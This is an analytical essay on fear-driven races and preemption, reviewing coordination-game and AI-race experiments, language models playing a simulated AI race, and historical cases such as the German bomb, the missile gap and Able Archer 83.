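Frydman and Nunnari had players choose whether to invest together over 300 rounds in which only one payoff changed. Half of the players saw values from a wide range and half from a narrow one. The theory behind the experiment assumes that people judge numbers more precisely when the range is narrow, and the players who saw the narrow range did behave less randomly and coordinate more often. In a second experiment, the players faced a computer whose strategy they knew, so they didn't have to guess what the other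 side would do. They still made many of the same errors. Frydman and Nunnari estimate that about half of the randomness in the first experiment came from imprecise perception of the payoffs.

This matters for the claim that an accurate public estimate brings back two equilibria, because two governments that interpret the same published test score slightly differently have something like private signals.

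Choices are harder to predict when players have unequal payoffs. *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (Heinemann, 2024) compared the full global-game theory with a simpler rule in games where their predictions differ. The simpler rule, under which each player assumes that any share of the others is equally likely to make a given choice, predicted individual choices better.

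The difference could matter for rival states. In the full theory, a calm state can make up for a nervous one, so that both hold back. If each instead assumes even odds, the nervous state races while the calm one holds back and gets S.

### Attacks with nothing to gain

In most of these games nobody profits by abandoning a partner who cooperates, so greed can't explain why cooperation fails. Some of the failures can come from confusion, since players in the experiment by Cabrales and colleagues chose the joint option 4 to 21 percent of the time even when the safe one was clearly better.

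Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) designed a *preemptive strike game* to isolate fear more directly. Two players each have money and a button. Whoever presses first pays a small cost and inflicts a much larger loss on the other player, who can then no longer strike. If neither presses before time runs out, both keep everything. F is therefore slightly below V, and S is far below both. In a comparison condition, only one player has a button, so that player has nothing to fear and could attack only out of spite or curiosity.

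People attacked much more often when the other player could attack too. In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-Induced Aggression*, Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) repeated the test with 176 participants and again found that fear, not spite, led to attacks. It made no difference whether the opponent belonged to the player's own group or another one, though the groups were arbitrary and had no history of conflict.

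These results support Schelling's starting point, that people who would rather leave each other alone may still strike first. They don't show whether one side's fear increases the other's, because the players could not see each other becoming afraid.

### An AI race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play rival companies developing a technology. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points,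 worth £2.

Choosing Unsafe also created a risk of losing everything earned in the race, but only for the winner. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half of the time faced half that risk.

If players could only choose Safe throughout or Unsafe throughout, the expected payoffs for a race of average length would be:

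| Maximum risk | V | F | M | S | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 2% | 56% |

The observed figures exclude the first round. The predictions come from the main setting of a model in which successful strategies spread through a population and players can copy their rival's last move.

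With a maximum risk of 10 percent, racing is best whatever the rival does, and two racers earn slightly more than two careful players. The two-strategy game is a trust dilemma when the maximum risk is between about 51.5 and 92.1 percent. Within that range, the even-odds rule favours racing below about 66 percent and restraint above it. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent should therefore have made people much more careful.

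Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the hypothesis that people would choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60, but they found almost the same behaviour at both levels. They had also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. People chose Unsafe somewhat more often at 10 percent, but the researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group at 60 percent.

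The prediction failed partly because real players could change course each round, which undermines unconditional restraint. A player who plays Unsafe once and Safe afterwards finishes half a step ahead of a rival who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, that single Unsafe move carries a risk of less than 7 percent. Once the model includes players who copy their rival's last move, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90 percent, the equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy the rival.

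### Copying a rival and falling behind

The other player's last move did predict people's choices. When a player had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the player's odds of responding with Unsafe by 80 to 90 percent. This fits strategic complements, although people may also have been retaliating or following what seemed to be the norm.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That estimate is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant in an analysis that leaves out each person's first move. The pattern also reverses after some histories. If a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead made another Unsafe choice more likely. In a simpler analysis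 that averages over all histories, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

Nobody assigned players to be ahead or behind, so position in the race partly reflects each player's own traits. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory and can't establish causes. A better test would put players ahead or behind at random before their first choice.

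The experiment also leaves out the central danger in most AI race models, a catastrophe that both sides would share, so it can't show how people respond to one. A setback harms only the winner, so coming second is safe, and one player's caution does not protect a reckless rival. Since Unsafe pays more in every round, greed may explain many of the choices.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models through the same game. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played 30 two-player races against copies of themselves. The table shows how often they chose Unsafe in the first five rounds:

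| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but most of the difference between the models and humans doesn't show in averages. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the races into 11 common patterns of play. Humans showed all 11, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two, both of which began with mutual restraint. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fit none of the 11.

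The models also reacted to different things. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of both humans and Claude Sonnet 5. The gap between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk mattered most for two of the Gemini models. Playing against copies of themselves probably exaggerated these differences, because cautious models met only cautious rivals and had little provocation to respond to.

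In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last, which looks like the human fear of falling behind. The pattern reversed when a sentence in the instructions described the company's executive as keen on risk. The model then chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when it was leading and 50 percent when it was last.

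Pham and colleagues also used 685 questions to test whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when they presented the same game with a different story. Larger models may well do better, but a sensible-looking series of moves doesn't show that a model has understood the incentives. For now, such simulations are poor substitutes for human players and even less suitable as substitutes for governments.

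### Role-playing an AI race

Role-playing games are more realistic than laboratory experiments but less controlled. In the tabletop game *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies as they develop increasingly powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the recollections of three facilitators who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

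Races usually developed, and companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Players tended to form an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military action to stop the other from deploying its most advanced system. Players sometimes agreed to slow down, and good outcomes almost always required some coordination, but players often deceived each other and struggled to establish trust. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events.

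The attacks by losing sides resemble the preventive sabotage described in the previous section, and the players who launched them could negotiate, form alliances and change their plans. However, a race was likely from the start, because the designers built the game around one and intended it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The games had no comparison group, and facilitators may remember dramatic endings best. The games show that players find this path to conflict plausible, but they do not measure how often real governments would take it.

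### From volunteers to governments

Laboratory experiments are best suited to testing claims about how people reason. Students who could see the payoffs did not work through even four steps of elimination, so it would be rash to assume that officials do so under pressure. Governments can employ analysts who know the argument, but a leader would also have to believe that the rival's leader had followed it.

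Experience is a larger difference between the students and governments. In the two-player experiment, students learned to distrust the joint option over dozens of rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner and a small loss. A government may face a decisive moment in an AI race only once, against a rival it has dealt with for decades. It might behave more like the students in their first rounds, when private signals made little difference, or more like the groups that earlier successes had made more trusting.

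Small stakes are another limitation of these experiments. The students in Frankfurt earned about 17 to 22 euros for up to two hours, and the largest possible bonus in the AI race experiment was £5. Cabrales and colleagues found that larger payoff differences brought behaviour closer to the risk-dominant outcome because participants learned more from their mistakes, but a state that mistakenly trusts a racing rival may not get another chance to apply what it learned.

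The theory's most important claim for governments is that restraint can collapse because S is terrible, even if S almost never happens. This claim is also among the hardest to test in the laboratory. In the global-games experiments, the worst result was to earn nothing or make a loss on one decision, and no researcher can ethically make volunteers fear what a government might fear from losing a war.

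## How often fear of being second has caused wars and technology races

Governments have faced such stakes, but few wars seem to have started because the attacker feared that the other side would strike first. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for preemptive wars among the interstate wars since 1816, counting a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. He found three, which the Carnegie Council lists as the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967.

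Reiter's explanation relies heavily on the political drawbacks of striking first. A state that does so looks like the aggressor and may lose allies it needs. According to RAND, these drawbacks outweighed a considerable military advantage in October 1973, when Israel decided not to strike Egypt before Egypt attacked. In the notation used here, they lower F. RAND also cites Reiter's second reason, that governments planning an attack usually hide their plans, so their victims rarely get the chance to preempt.

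### What a count of wars can miss

Preemptive wars might be rare because governments work hard to prevent them. During the Cold War, both superpowers put missiles in hardened silos and submarines so that neither could gain much by striking first. But this can't be the whole explanation, because all three preemptive wars Reiter identified date from 1914 or later, and few governments in the century before 1914 designed their forces to reassure a rival.

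A first-strike advantage can also contribute to wars that historians attribute to other causes. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* points out that such an advantage shrinks the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two equal states dispute a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. Each expects 40 from a war, so each will accept any share of at least 40. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning to 56 percent, each will demand at least 46. A settlement is still possible, but if both also overestimate their chances by five percentage points, each will demand at least 51 and they will fight. Without the first-strike advantage, the same overconfidence would have left room for a deal. A historian would probably blame the war on miscalculation, although neither cause was enough by itself.

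Reiter's definition also leaves out preventive wars, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. RAND lists eight such wars between major powers since 1792, including Japan's attacks on Russia in 1904 and on the United States in 1941. The list also includes Germany's war on Russia in 1914, although RAND describes the crisis of July 1914 as a classic case of preemption too. One of Reiter's three cases, the war of 1914, is therefore open to dispute.

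A later dataset covers both kinds of war. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, sorted the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 by whether each side wanted to change the existing order (a "revisionist" state) or was content with it (a "status quo" state):

| Attacker | Target | Wars | Preemptive or preventive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisionist | Status quo | 53 | No |
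| Status quo | Revisionist | 15 | Almost certainly |
| Revisionist | Revisionist | 9 | Unclear |
| Status quo | Status quo | 2 | Probably |

Lindley's best estimate is that 23 of the wars, or 29 percent, were preemptive or preventive. He reasons that a state acting from fear can't choose when to attack, so it will often do so while weaker than its opponent. The 15 status quo states that attacked revisionists had on average 45 percent of the two sides' combined power, while revisionists attacking status quo states had 70 percent. Adding the 11 less certain wars to the 15 raises the 45 percent average only to 48 percent, which suggests that about eight of the 11 belong with the 15.

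The method is crude, and it counts even the Vietnam War as preemptive or preventive, because the databases code the United States as the attacker and North Vietnam as the revisionist. The databases also don't record how imminent a threat was, so Lindley can't separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. But if Reiter's count is roughly right, most of the 23 must have been preventive, so fear of a rival's future strength seems to have caused many more wars than fear of an imminent attack.

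Evidence on military technology is no clearer. Jervis argued that war is more likely when technology favours the attacker, but Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, found only mixed support for this.

Reiter's finding may be weak evidence about technology races, because his main explanation doesn't apply to them. A government that secretly funds a laboratory does not look like an aggressor and can usually stop if its fears prove wrong. The same fear could therefore cause many races and very few wars. Testing this would require a list of races that happened and a list of races that states avoided, and the second would be very hard to compile. Historians have instead studied individual cases in which one side greatly overestimated the other.

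### The German atomic bomb

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum for the British government explaining how to make a uranium bomb. They thought Germany might already be working on one. They argued that no shelter would give effective protection on a large scale, so the best reply to a German bomb would be to threaten Germany with a similar one. They urged Britain to start work at once, even if it never intended to use the bomb in an attack, and their motive was almost entirely fear that Germany would get one first.

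The fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Albert Einstein had warned President Roosevelt in August 1939 that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Germany had a uranium project, but in 1942 its leaders decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb. The Americans had no firm proof of this until late 1944, when the Alsos intelligence mission found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg.

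The discovery did not stop the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory around the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had no bomb programme to fear, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. This is one man's memory of a conversation four decades earlier, but it is consistent with the fact that the project continued after its original justification had gone.

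*Historical Trends on Preemption* describes the Manhattan Project as a preemptive race against supposed German efforts, which fits the project's beginnings. The Allies had only fragments of intelligence about Germany and no alarming public announcement to react to, so they acted on private doubt. By 1945, however, there were other reasons to continue: the war with Japan, possible future rivalry with the Soviet Union, and a huge investment that was close to producing a weapon.

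The case also differs from a trust dilemma because the two sides were already at war, so there was no mutual restraint to preserve. A bomb that could end the war would have been valuable even without a German programme. Germany was also not racing out of fear of the Allied project. When its leading physicists, interned in England, heard about Hiroshima, some of them at first refused to believe it.

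Secrecy did alert the Soviet Union. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin, correctly, that this pointed to a secret bomb project. Soviet spies were also reporting on the Allied work, so it is hard to say how much difference his letter made.

### The missile gap

The United States' fear of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s was much more public. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and then launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies had to guess how many missiles would follow. Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives their forecasts for 1960:

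| Forecast or result | Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1960 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, late 1957 | 500 |
| CIA, late 1957 | 100 |
| CIA, early 1960 | 36 |
| Actually deployed by the end of the year | 2 |

The first Soviet missile went on duty in January 1960, four months after the first American one was operational.

The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, drafted in 1968, argues that the agency's estimates contributed to the scare but did not cause it. It blames the Soviet successes of 1957 and public comparisons between forecasts of Soviet missiles and American plans. The CIA had an interest in defending its record, but the timing partly supports its argument. Its forecast for 1960 fell by almost two thirds while politicians continued to warn of a gap. If secret intelligence had been driving the alarm, it should have faded as the forecasts fell.

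This looks like the effect of a public signal, because everyone had seen Sputnik and knew that everyone else had too, whereas few people saw the revised estimates. But the publicity multiplier in Morris and Shin's model depends on each state considering how its rival will react to the news. Americans were mostly worried about what Sputnik revealed about Soviet strength, and they could have reacted just as strongly without thinking about Soviet beliefs.

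Domestic interests also favored high estimates of Soviet missile strength. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, produced the highest forecast. According to John Gresham, the armed services' own intelligence branches often had more influence than the CIA until the late 1950s. Congressional hearings gave critics of President Eisenhower a platform, and John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap against the Republicans in his 1960 campaign. British analysts estimated the Soviet intercontinental force more accurately from much the same raw intelligence, which suggests that the American error came partly from assumptions. Those assumptions may have been sincere, since officers whose job is to prepare for the worst may also expect it.

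Aerial and satellite photographs eventually corrected the estimates. President Kennedy learned from estimates in September 1961 that the gap was a myth, according to the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The United States continued its build-up anyway and eventually deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. By then it had strategic reasons to continue even without a gap, such as replacing vulnerable bombers with missiles that could survive an attack. The Air Force and its suppliers also wanted the programme, so its survival doesn't show which reason mattered more.

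In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, publicly corrected the error by announcing that even after a surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in striking first. This reassured Americans, but it also showed Khrushchev that they had seen through his boasts, and it probably increased Soviet fear. A year later he was placing missiles in Cuba, and many historians think one of his aims was to make up for the imbalance.

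### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations with Moscow were already poor. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a first strike.

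American officials disagreed about how seriously to take this. An intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not perceived a real danger of imminent war. But in 1990 a board that advised the president on intelligence thought the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", although it admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to judge. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* lists some of the board's evidence: Soviet forces raised their alert levels, moved nuclear weapons from storage to forward positions and flew many more reconnaissance missions than usual.

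In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) uses archives from across the former Soviet bloc to argue that no Soviet leader considered a preemptive strike. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and reported that its nuclear phase was for training and did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. A well-placed East German spy at NATO saw no preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to the circuits NATO would use to release nuclear weapons and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main committee, next met on 15 November and discussed only domestic matters.

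Gordievsky had linked the scare to RYaN, a Soviet project to detect preparations for a nuclear attack from signs such as unusually full car parks at government offices. Miles finds that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. Its designers did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986, and many intelligence officers distrusted it. KGB posts abroad had to report worrying information even when their own officers doubted it, so the project could still have produced alarm, but this would have reflected bureaucratic habit rather than what Soviet leaders believed.

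Further evidence appeared after Miles's article. In February 2021, the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, publicised a memo by Leonard Perroots, who was the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise. The group's notice, *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021), reports that one Soviet air army's alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Miles repeated his view a month later in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021).

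The two sides are partly answering different questions. The memo is good evidence that some Soviet units prepared to use nuclear weapons, but they may have been preparing to retaliate. It is not direct evidence of whether leaders in Moscow considered striking first, and Miles has better evidence on that question. His strongest point about the alert itself is less certain. He says the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise turned to nuclear use, and argues that a frightened government would have kept its forces ready. But according to The Week's summary of the 1990 report, the alert ended when the exercise did.

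Perroots had advised against raising the alert level of American forces in response. The 1990 report, as quoted by the National Security Archive, called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Insider's *A NATO War Game Had the Soviet Union Readying for Nuclear War* (2021) quotes Perroots as writing that he was uncertain what he would have advised had he known what he learned later. A matching American alert would have been the kind of evidence Soviet observers were looking for. His incomplete information may have helped to prevent escalation driven by mutual fear, if it could have started that week.

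Six weeks before Able Archer, a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted this at once. In Schelling's warning-system model, a government that becomes more afraid reacts to weaker evidence, but these officers dismissed what looked like strong evidence. Torigian (2021), in *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, suggests that the incident may reveal more about stability in a crisis than Able Archer does, since Able Archer was a familiar annual exercise. However, the satellite system was only a year old, so Petrov and his superiors may have dismissed the warning more because they distrusted the system than because they trusted the Americans.

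President Reagan's belief that the Soviets feared an attack moved him towards reassurance rather than a race. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that they were so afraid of attack that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended one. Torigian notes that Reagan's belief in a war scare helped lead him to seek a steadier relationship with Moscow. His response differed from the one in the models, where a leader who learns that a rival is frightened has reason to expect an attack.

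### Private doubt, public alarm or domestic interest

States may build the same weapons because they fear a rival's secret programme, because they are reacting to public news, or because their armed forces want more weapons. The natural way to tell these causes apart is to look at what happens when the fear turns out to be mistaken. If private doubt was the cause, better intelligence should slow the programme, while a programme that rests on domestic interests should continue. Both the Manhattan Project and the American missile programme continued after the fears behind them turned out to be mistaken.

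But this doesn't prove that fear was unimportant at the start, because a race changes the situation that began it. By the time the truth emerged, the United States had paid much of the cost of the bomb, and in the missile case the Soviet Union had a growing force of its own and new reasons to enlarge it. Some officials also moved from fearing Germany to fearing the Soviet Union. A programme may therefore begin because of private doubt and continue because of domestic interests, so its main cause can change over time.

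Statements by the people involved don't settle the matter either. Fear is a respectable reason for building a weapon, so officials who want a larger budget will cite it whether or not they are afraid, and they may well be afraid. Former Soviet commanders who deny that there was a war scare in 1983 have reputations to protect, and so does a defector whose importance depends on there having been one. *Historical Trends on Preemption* adds that heading off a threat may destroy the evidence that it was real.

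These cases are also famous because something dramatic happened or nearly happened. Historians have far less reason to write about years in which two governments received alarming reports, doubted them and did nothing, even though such years would show how often fear fails to start a race.

Better records from both sides would help, especially of what officials believed before they knew the outcome. Many are still secret, and some have become harder to find. According to the National Security Archive, the State Department removed its Able Archer documents from the official published record after an appeals court ruled in 2024 that the CIA could withhold the Perroots memo. The Archive had kept copies and republished them.
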